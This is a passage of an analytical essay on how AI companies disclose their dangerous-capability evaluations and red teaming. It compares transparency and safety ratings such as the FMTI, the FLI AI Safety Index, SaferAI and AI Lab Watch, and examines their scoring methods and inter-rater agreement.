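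The Google DeepMind case is the most relevant to red teaming. The company published results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human scores. Its conclusion, however, appeared to rest on open-ended qualitative testing in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably get testers through every difficult step. The testers knew which hazard they were looking for but had no fixed script. Google DeepMind gave no details of this red teaming, so readers could check only the multiple-choice results.

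*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organization Epoch AI, roughly measures how common this kind of evidence was. Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the top scores on such tests and that it's uncertain what those scores imply about real danger.

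Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but that Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Epoch AI considered the precaution for Opus 4 largely justified. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman objected that it could still be dangerous. He also noticed that Anthropic had changed how it described LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written that the benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, but with Claude 4 it reported only that its models were below the threshold.

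Meta's record on elicitation was the worst Stein-Perlman described. Meta got low scores on an earlier set of cyber tests, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. Other researchers then let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. As Stein-Perlman acknowledged, Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests weren't good evidence for that. In the next edition, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but used the same method again.

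A footnote to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* also mentioned Amazon, which had reported only a little red teaming of its Nova models.

### The RE-Bench case

RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, on which 100% corresponds very roughly to the performance of a human expert. The maximum score is much higher. Anthropic tested two of its models on some of the tasks, and METR had already tested the older model on the same ones:

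| Model | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | METR | 51% |

Anthropic measured a 3-point improvement from the older model to the newer one, but its result for the older model differed from METR's by 30 points. If the gap arose because METR was better at getting the model to perform, then Anthropic's 24% is weak evidence of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do, and the model may be closer to the threshold than it appears.

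Anthropic wrote in its system card that the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in "internal infrastructure". Stein-Perlman considered this evasive. He thought Anthropic should have given METR's figure and explained how much of the gap came from elicitation and how much from how each organization calculated its score. He conceded that METR reported its results in a complicated way and that he hadn't looked into it.

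That concession matters because another of his examples shows how much the scoring method alone can change a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A difference in scoring could therefore account for much or all of the 30 points, even if Anthropic did nothing badly. His criticism of the disclosure still holds, because readers of the system card couldn't tell which explanation was right.

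He also objected that Anthropic had run the model only four times on one task, although the results varied a lot. The standard error of an average of four runs is half the standard deviation of a single run. If single runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have a standard error of 5, and an improvement of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

On another test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each problem. It had earlier planned to allow ten attempts and count a single success as a pass, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Such a model would pass about 65% of the time under the earlier rule. Stein-Perlman thought the change was unreasonable, though he mentioned that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

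### How people responded

No company replied in the comments on the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. One commenter claimed to have found previously unknown software flaws with Claude Sonnet 4 and took this as proof that the cyber tests had understated the model's abilities.

Another reader partly defended Anthropic's high thresholds. This reader argued that benchmarks don't require a model to remember things over a long period or learn on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use to a real attacker. A company would then be right to worry only about extremely high scores. That defense of the thresholds is reasonable, but it doesn't address Anthropic's reporting, and the same reader couldn't see why the company had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

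When asked what followed from his findings, Stein-Perlman said he didn't know. He doubted that test results had much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, and he wondered whether dangerous-capability evaluations mattered at all, even though he gave risk assessment the highest weight on his scorecard. He still thought good evaluations were better than none.

By August 2025, the companies had changed their position on biology. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and relied on filters to block harmful answers and on security to stop extremists from stealing the models. The companies were referring to models newer than o3, so this doesn't prove that he had been right about o3. But the change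 made attacks on safeguards much more important, and his scorecard gave Anthropic only 12%, OpenAI 5% and Google DeepMind 4% in that area.

### After September 2025

Stein-Perlman had planned to extend AI Safety Claims Analysis to safeguards, but he stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for his newsletter, lists no issues after that month. The scores therefore don't cover any models released in 2026.

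Nobody appears to have taken over either site. Parts of the work continue elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute has drawn on Stein-Perlman's tracker of companies' safety research. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the STREAM reporting standard. The first version of STREAM concentrates on benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, so it would be little help with the unpublished red teaming behind Google DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also a checklist of what a report should contain. A company could include every item and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support, which is the mistake Stein-Perlman had been looking for.

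## Has disclosure of red teaming declined?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, concluded that companies had become less transparent. They had on some topics, but the lower average doesn't show that they disclosed less about red teaming, because the team replaced or rewrote every question about risk testing for 2025. About two-thirds of the fall came from scoring a different set of companies.

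Other evidence is mixed. Meta disclosed less about risk for Llama 4 than for Llama 2, but disclosed more again in 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI lower grades for risk assessment in July 2026 than it had seven months earlier. Several companies have also weakened their promises.

### The index itself caused much of the 2024 rise

In 2024, companies answered the FMTI team's questions for the first time and could include facts they had never published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been about 44, a rise of 7 points instead of 21.

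AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most. Its score rose from 25 to 75, even though the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years. AI21 Labs had answered the questions, disclosing for example the carbon emissions from training, and had published its first model card for Jurassic-2. The team also scored the same OpenAI model, GPT-4, in both years. OpenAI disclosed only one new fact, about detecting machine-generated content, and gained one point.

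The new information is useful to readers, but the 2024 average reflects what companies disclosed when researchers asked them 100 specific questions, while the 2023 average reflects what they had published unprompted. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the same study, also treats the improvement with caution. It describes transparency as having declined for several years and a reversal as unlikely in the near term.

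### Where the 17 points went

The team scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine appear in both editions. The published scores give these averages:

| Developers compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

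The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. These four have no 2024 scores for comparison, so their low scores are not evidence of a decline. BigCode, the most transparent developer of 2024, was among those that dropped out. It is an open research collaboration that the team scored together with Hugging Face and ServiceNow, and it had scored 85 and satisfied every risk indicator. The team excluded developers that aren't companies in 2025, which is probably why BigCode is missing.

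The share of developers that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 (14 of the 19 the FMTI team contacted) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). One company that declined told the team that this type of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although such companies took the top three places. Another said its staff were too busy. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team had to write them in 2025.

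The six reports written by the team average 25 points, and the seven written by companies average 54. To test whether companies that decline to write a report are simply more secretive, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

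That gap is larger than it looks, because every company earned two of the six points, for its terms of use and its change log. On the other four, companies that write reports averaged 2.6 and those that don't averaged 1.5. So companies that don't write reports probably are more secretive, and a good part of the gap in total scores would remain even if they started writing them.

Anthropic lost only 5 points after it stopped writing its own report, perhaps because it still worked closely with the team on corrections. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because the change of model, the change of author and a change in Mistral's attitude could each explain part of it. Its 2024 flagship, Mistral 7B, had open weights, but its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, did not. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model.

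Among the seven companies that wrote reports both times, the average hides large movements in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The other five fell: Meta from 60 to 31, OpenAI from 49 to 35, AI21 Labs from 75 to 66, Google from 47 to 41, and Amazon from 41 to 39. The median change was a fall of 6 points. (In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Meta's drop since 2024 as 23 points, but that is its drop since 2023.)

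Even these comparisons are between two different tests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Another 55 were new, and the team made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some changes made points harder to earn. For example, an incomplete description of a model's capabilities is no longer enough. Others made points easier to earn. A company that depends on a supplier for a figure, such as the energy used in training, can now get the point by disclosing that it depends on the supplier and naming it.

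The 2025 average of 41 is close to the average of 37 in 2023, when all the questions were new to companies. If companies get better at answering an index as they get used to it, some of the fall in 2025 came from changes to the index.

The nine unchanged indicators are the fairest basis for comparison. Wan and colleagues found some clear declines in disclosure. AI21 Labs no longer discloses how much data it trained on, OpenAI no longer names its computing provider, and Meta gives the type of chip it used but not the number. But Wan and colleagues don't publish a total for the nine indicators, so it is unclear how much disclosure has declined on that constant set.

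### No unchanged question covers risk testing

None of those losses concerns red teaming. The nine unchanged indicators apparently do not cover risk testing. Wan and colleagues do not list the nine, but they describe all five current risk indicators as new, or as replacements or mergers of older ones.

The fall in the headline score therefore can't show that companies disclose less about their red teaming. The old and new risk scores are also hard to compare, because the 2025 score adds limitations and trustworthiness, and companies had earned only 29% of the trustworthiness points in 2024.

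Subject to that warning, these are the scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions. The 2023 risk scores come from Stanford CRFM, and the 2024 risk scores are the 2023 scores plus the changes that *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports.

| Company | Total 2023 | Total 2024 | Total 2025 | Risk 2023 | Risk 2024 | Risk 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 29% | 57% | 60% |
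| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0% | 43% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 29% | 86% | 60% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 29% | 43% | 20% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 | 33% | 60% | 43% |

The first two editions had seven risk indicators and the third had five, so the value of one indicator rose from about 14 percentage points of the risk score to 20. Anthropic, Google and Meta account for nearly all of the fall in the average risk score in 2025. The risk scores of AI21 Labs, Amazon and OpenAI hardly changed. OpenAI lost 14 points overall, but on risk it went from four indicators out of seven to three out of five.

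Anthropic's lower score is poor evidence that it became more secretive about testing, and the weakest evidence of the three. The two points it missed in 2025, for outside testing before release and for reproducibility, both came under new or stricter scoring rules, and it still published detailed results for Claude 4.

Google's case is less clear because both stricter rules and its refusal to name or count its outside testers hurt its score. Google and other companies are also more open now about what they withhold. Google acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon did so for 33. In earlier editions, companies left some of these answers blank, so acknowledging the gaps can make them look more secretive than before.

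Counting the companies that published any risk results gives a rough comparison that depends less on the rules. In 2024, 5 of 14 developers (36%) had evaluated unintentional harm, such as bias, and 4 of 14 (29%) had evaluated intentional harm, such as disinformation. In 2025, 4 of 13 (31%) published risk evaluations. All four were among the nine returning companies, a share of 44%.

The number of companies that described their risks fell from 12 of 14 to 9 of 13 in 2025, when the rule was stricter. Three of the four that failed in 2025 were newcomers, and eight of the nine returning companies passed. With so few companies, one can change these percentages considerably, but they show no sign of a general decline in disclosure.

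Disclosure about safeguards seems to have improved. The average score for measures built into the model rose from 26% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. For the six companies in the table, it rose from 37% to 43% and then 53%, although Meta's score dropped from 60% to zero. Part of this rise may be unrelated to testing, because one of the five indicators is now about preventing theft of the model, and eight of the 13 companies earned that point.

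A second set of answers to the 2025 questions would allow a proper comparison, but in early December 2026 the latest edition of the index on Stanford CRFM's site was from December 2025.

### Missing, late and thinner documents

A missing document is in some ways better evidence than a score because it doesn't depend on scoring rules. Stanford HAI reports that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, bringing the number of major developers with a missing or late document in 2025 to three.

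Meta is the clearest case of a decline. Its technical report for Llama 2 grouped the risks it had considered into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4 when they scored Meta on permitted and prohibited model behavior. Meta earned its only risk point by listing risks in its answers to the index. Its risk score fell from 71% to 20%, by far the largest fall of the six, which is consistent with the lack of a technical report for Llama 4. Meta may have tested Llama 4 as thoroughly as Llama 2 and published less about it.

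Google's delay did not affect its risk score. Only one of the five risk indicators requires a company to publish results at release, and Google missed that point for a different reason. But if a model card appears weeks after a model, people use the model in the meantime without knowing what the tests found.

A developer can also publish its system card on time but leave out something it used to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how it detects misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and how it warns, suspends or bans users. Wan and colleagues found much less detail on this in the o3 card, but that card has numerical results for all three dangers OpenAI tracks under its safety framework. It would be hard to call either card more open without deciding which topic matters more.

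The examples from 2026 are mostly of this kind. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the previous model for many of the details. Reusing a report is reasonable if the two models are nearly the same, but readers have to trust Google that they are.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported human uplift trials for earlier models but not for the ones the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026. If the companies ran no trials on the later models, they had nothing to disclose, and the decline was in testing. xAI may be a more serious case, because the institute had to rely on the card for an older Grok model, which suggests xAI hadn't published anything newer on risk testing.

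Meta, by contrast, disclosed more. It published risk levels for its 2026 model, Muse Spark, and named the outside organizations that had helped with testing. In 2025, it hadn't told the FMTI team which outside parties it had contracted.

### Lower grades at the top of the FLI Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. These are its Risk Assessment grades from the last two:

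| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |

If the institute rounds scores down, a fall from B to C+ is a loss of between 0.3 and 1.0 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Readers who look only at the overall scores would miss it. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, because it improved in four of the other five domains. OpenAI's went from 2.31 to 2.28. Readers who look only at the FMTI totals could make the opposite mistake, because OpenAI's total fell sharply while its risk score held steady.

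These lower grades could mean that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less, but there are other explanations. The missing uplift trials probably counted against both companies. A more dangerous model can lower a company's grade even if the company's testing and openness stay the same. Reviewers may also expect more each year, and no fixed rule prevents this.

The survey is another possible influence. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Their answers gave the reviewers information they wouldn't otherwise have had. Five companies also took part in July 2026, this time including Meta but not xAI. Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell slightly. Axios reported that Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth overall while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

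Survey participation doesn't fully explain the lower grades. Z.ai returned the 2026 survey and still fell from D+ to F, though it admitted in its answers that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Anthropic left most of the questions about outside testing blank, which probably lowered its grade, but OpenAI answered them in detail and also fell two steps. The July 2026 edition was still the latest in early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the fall was temporary.

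### Weaker promises, and disclosure that outsiders can't see

Anthropic's leading score in SaferAI's ratings also fell, from the equivalent of 44% in October 2024 to 34% in 2026, but SaferAI changed what it measured in between, so the drop may not reflect a decline in disclosure. The July 2025 and 2026 ratings are easier to compare, but in July 2025 the leading developers received so little credit for open-ended red teaming that a further decline would hardly have shown.

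The wording of the safety frameworks has changed more than the scores. Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened passages that had promised red teaming. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Those commitments mattered for red teaming because a bad enough result was supposed to stop development.

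Some disclosure may also be shifting from the public to regulators. Wan and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires little public transparency from developers of foundation models. The accompanying code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing all or part of what they document but doesn't require it. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the full code, and xAI had signed part of it. A developer could therefore tell regulators more about its red teaming while telling the public less, and a rating that relies on public documents would reflect only the decline in public disclosure.

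## Would other graders reach the same scores?

Other graders would usually reach the same scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), as long as they read the same answers. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their decisions in 2025. The other three raters have published no comparable figure. Mostly the same companies come out ahead on testing across the ratings, with Meta as the main exception. The order of companies with similar scores, however, often depends on the weights or on a few borderline scoring decisions.

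### Two scorers, one answer

In 2025 the two scorers graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company.

Some of their agreement would have happened by luck. Most answers earned no point, so two people who handed out zeros most of the time without reading anything would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

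A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wan and colleagues don't report kappa, but it can be estimated by assuming that both scorers award points at the same rate. The two scorers did their work before the companies replied to their draft scores, when the companies had about 31% of the points. At that rate, both scorers would award a point by chance 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of the time and both would refuse it 0.69 × 0.69 = 47.6% of the time, so chance agreement is 57.2%. The scorers actually agreed 89.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.75. Using the companies' final share of 41% instead gives about 0.78.

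The assumption has little effect on kappa, which would still be about 0.75 even if the same scorer had been more generous in all 138 disagreements.

Agreement was much lower in a related study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government, starting in 2023. The study split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on red teaming, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 decisions.

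| Scoring exercise | Raw agreement | Share of points awarded | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI 2023 | 85.2% | 37% | 0.68 |
| FMTI 2024 | 85.3% | 58% | 0.70 |
| FMTI 2025 | 89.4% | 31–41% | 0.75–0.78 |
| White House commitments | 75.6% | 53% | 0.51 |

Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", but by a common rule of thumb that word applies only to a kappa above 0.6. They mainly blame the wording of the promises, since it is unclear, for example, what would count as "protecting children". Differences in detail between the companies' documents also contributed. Two of the four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the FMTI, which uses a similar method, so the lower figure is probably due more to the questions and the evidence than to careless scoring.

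The FMTI's improvement in 2025 fits that explanation. The team made many of its rules more specific and, for the first time, gave companies a sample answer for every indicator. The companies' answers became more uniform, which presumably made them easier to score.

If the remaining disagreements fell in random directions, two scorers' totals for the same company would typically differ by about three points. Google's lead over Amazon, 41 to 39, is therefore too small to mean much, but IBM's 95 would still be high. The risk score is more sensitive to disagreement because it has only five indicators, so one changed decision moves it by 20 percentage points. Wan and colleagues don't give a separate agreement rate for those indicators, but at the average rate, the scorers would have disagreed on about seven of the 65 risk decisions.

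Outsiders might also agree with the team less often than its members agree with each other. The scorers belong to the group that wrote the rules, so they know what the group meant. An outside grader could easily have denied OpenAI the point for contracted evaluators, because the company's answer didn't show that the two government institutes were under contract. Losing that point would cut OpenAI's risk score from 60% to 40%.

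### Finding the evidence is harder to repeat

The agreement rate measures only how consistently people judge an answer they have been given. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, the FMTI team first had to find the evidence. It tested this step by running an AI search agent alongside its human searchers.

The agent looked for information on each indicator in the company's own web pages and documents, with up to ten searches per indicator. Team members then compared the results:

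| Company | Indicators where the agent found more | Indicators where people found more |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 17 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 9 |
| xAI | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 9 |
| Midjourney | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 13 | 8 |

On average, one search found more information than the other on 21 of 100 indicators, about twice the rate at which the two scorers disagreed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because extra information doesn't always change a score from 0 to 1. Still, a second team searching from scratch could easily end up with different evidence.

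The agent did best where facts were scattered over many pages, as with usage policies, and worst where it had to read a long technical document closely. For the 30 indicators about the model itself, which include the five on risk, it found more information on about four per company and less on two or three. People made all the scoring decisions, and experts had to remove material the agent returned that looked relevant but wasn't.

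The agent ran on Claude 4, the Anthropic model that the index was scoring, which could have skewed its results. It found extra material on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly the average.

The companies' replies had a larger measured effect. After seeing its draft scores, the average company clarified, corrected or added to its answers on 18.9 indicators, and its total rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A grader who never wrote to the companies would therefore have given an average of about 31 instead of 41.

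The gain was probably uneven. All seven companies that wrote reports took part in the process, but Wan and colleagues name only two of the other six, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as having engaged with the team over their draft scores. If the remaining four gained nothing, the other nine gained about 14 points each. That would add to the advantage that companies already get from writing their own reports. The team also made a few changes unrelated to the replies because it had applied its rules inconsistently across companies, an error that agreement between two scorers on a single answer can't reveal.

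### Three ratings without an agreement rate

SaferAI's method includes some checking, but not independent double scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper on its latest ratings, explains that the team reviewed and revised the first scores until few disagreements remained, but doesn't report how many there were at the start. This is a weaker test than scoring the same text blind, because someone who reviews a score has already seen the number and the argument for it.

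They also acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about whether to give a score of 25% or 50%. But they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so an outsider could hide the scores, rescore a sample and calculate the agreement in a few days.

Until someone does, the best available check is to compare SaferAI with itself. These are its scores for risk identification, the dimension that contains open-ended red teaming:

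| Company | July 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

Google DeepMind and xAI had updated their frameworks in the meantime. SaferAI mentions no update by the other three, yet Meta fell from first place to third and OpenAI rose from third to first. Changes to the criteria may explain some of this. Either way, readers shouldn't give much weight to a gap of five points.

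The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades for the FLI Index confidential, so nobody outside the institute can calculate how closely they agree. It also doesn't publish how many of the seven reviewers graded Risk Assessment. Reviewers choose their own weights, so two of them could agree about every piece of evidence and still give different grades. The institute acknowledges that this freedom is in tension with consistency.

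If four reviewers graded each company, and their grades for a company had a standard deviation of one letter, the average would have a standard error of half a letter. That is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, joined the panel for that edition. Replacing one of four reviewers with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce the average by a quarter of a letter. The change in the panel could have contributed to the lower grades for Anthropic and OpenAI, though there is no evidence that it did.

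Experts can disagree more than that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that when three experts rated AI responses in a mental health setting, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They agreed least on the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement was systematic because they held different views about what an AI should do.

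Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.27, that is about 0.60 for four raters and 0.72 for seven. The FLI panel probably does better, because the companies differ so much that almost anyone would rank Anthropic's testing above Mistral's. But averaging can't remove the effect of who is on the panel. One reviewer thought the usual focus of testing was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A panel of people with that view might grade every company lower.

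Zach Stein-Perlman was AI Lab Watch's only grader. He explained many of his scores, so readers can dispute them, but they can't separate the evidence from his opinion of it. A single grader may score companies more consistently than a changing panel would, but may also repeat the same mistake throughout.

### Five companies on five scales

Comparing the ratings is another way to see whether different graders reach similar conclusions. These are the parts of each that come closest to testing, from editions published between July and December 2025, plus the red-teaming scores from the White House study:

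| Company | FMTI, risks | FLI Index, Risk Assessment | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment | SaferAI, risk identification | SaferAI, open-ended red teaming | White House study, red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | B | 44% | 28% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 60% | B | 32% | 27% | 3% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | 29% | 17% | 0% | 67% |
| Meta | 20% | D | 1% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
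| xAI | 0% | D | 1% | 5% | 0% | Not scored |

SaferAI gives Anthropic 0% for red teaming, while the White House study gives it 100%. Both scores can be right because they measure different things. The White House study gives one point for public evidence of internal red teaming, one for external red teaming, and one for covering all the risks that the companies promised to examine, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to bias and models that copy themselves. SaferAI looked for a written commitment, which Anthropic hadn't made.

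The order of the companies is more consistent across graders than the level of their scores. Among the ten possible pairs of the five companies, the FMTI, the FLI Index and AI Lab Watch never rank any pair in opposite orders, although they have some ties. The White House study doesn't contradict them either.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models rated how exposed jobs are to AI. The ranking of jobs was reproducible, but the number that counted as "highly exposed" depended on how strict the rater was. Readers of the AI company ratings should likewise trust "Anthropic is ahead of Meta on testing" more than "Anthropic is at 44%".

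Apart from OpenAI's narrow lead over Anthropic on open-ended red teaming, every contradiction in the table involves Meta's 33% from SaferAI, the highest risk identification score of the five. According to the weights and scores reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Meta had 69% for risk modeling, which is worth 40% of the dimension. About 28 of its 33 points therefore came from describing how a danger could lead to harm, which is useful preparation for a test but not a test itself. Without risk modeling, the scores would be about 21% for OpenAI, 20% for Anthropic, 12% for Google DeepMind, and 8% each for Meta and xAI. The only contradictions left would be OpenAI's small leads over Anthropic in the two SaferAI columns, since AI Lab Watch puts Anthropic ahead.

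Google DeepMind's results also depend on the question each grader asked. Under the FMTI's strict rules, it scored no higher than Meta, while the FLI reviewers and Stein-Perlman could credit it for the testing it described.

The largest conflict is over IBM, which is not in the table. It earned all five FMTI risk points but 0% for red teaming in the White House study, where Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence that IBM red-teamed its models, either internally or with outsiders. A few months later, IBM told the FMTI team that it paid two security companies to red-team its models. IBM may not have published this before, or the White House scorers may have missed it. The same scorers gave IBM the point for publicly reporting on adversarial testing, so its record seems inconsistent even within that study.

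### The raters read each other

The raters drew on one another's work, so their agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent raters. The FLI Index takes the indicators and underlying evidence for its Safety Frameworks grade from SaferAI. For its Existential Safety grade, it uses AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research and adds newer work and more companies. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in a draft of the company's own framework. The White House study took its method from the first FMTI.

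None of this sharing directly concerns the FLI grade for Risk Assessment, so agreement between that grade and AI Lab Watch's score is stronger evidence than agreement about safety frameworks. But both relied heavily on the same system cards, so both would probably overrate a company that described its tests too favorably.

The shared evidence does allow one rough experiment. FLI's reviewers graded the companies' frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence but without adopting its scores:

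| Company | FLI Index, Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | SaferAI, latest overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | 16% |

SaferAI and the FLI panel rank the developers in the same order except for Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one point apart at SaferAI. The FLI panel gives much higher scores, since a B- is well over half of the maximum and 34% is about a third. The comparison is imperfect because the FLI reviewers also had newer evidence, including Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

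### Changing the weights

Two graders who agree on every score may still rank companies differently if they disagree about what matters most. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight. Suppose another rater counted one of them double:

| Company | Equal weights | Risk identification doubled | Risk analysis and evaluation doubled | Risk treatment doubled | Risk governance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
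| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic in two of the four cases, but the lead is so small that it could come from rounding in the published scores. Google DeepMind passes Meta in one case. Anthropic and OpenAI always take the top two places, G42 comes third, and xAI is last of the six.

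OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place if risk identification counted for about 36% of the total instead of 25%. Someone who cares mainly about the search for new dangers could easily choose that weight, while someone who thinks good governance makes everything else possible would give governance more weight, putting Anthropic further ahead.

Anthropic's first place in the FLI Index depends much less on the weight given to testing. OpenAI led on Risk Assessment in July 2026, but by less than 0.4 points, and Anthropic led in the other five domains. Risk Assessment would have to count for at least 57% of the overall score, instead of a sixth, to put OpenAI first. First place in AI Lab Watch's ratings also depended fairly little on the weights.

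The White House study contains a similar test, apparently by accident. Its main ranking weights all 30 indicators equally, which puts Google ahead of Microsoft, 77% to 73%. Its table of results by commitment includes an average that weights the eight commitments equally, which puts Microsoft ahead, 74% to 72%.

### Slips in the published scores

Someone trying to reproduce these ratings would also find inconsistent figures. Wan and colleagues give 2025 totals of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta in most places, but 43 and 28 in one passage. The published average of 40.69 shows that the higher figures are correct, since with them the 13 totals add up to 529. The lower figures would give an average of 40.23. The same passage ranks Meta eighth, although DeepSeek's 32 points should put Meta ninth. Perhaps the passage was left over from a draft.

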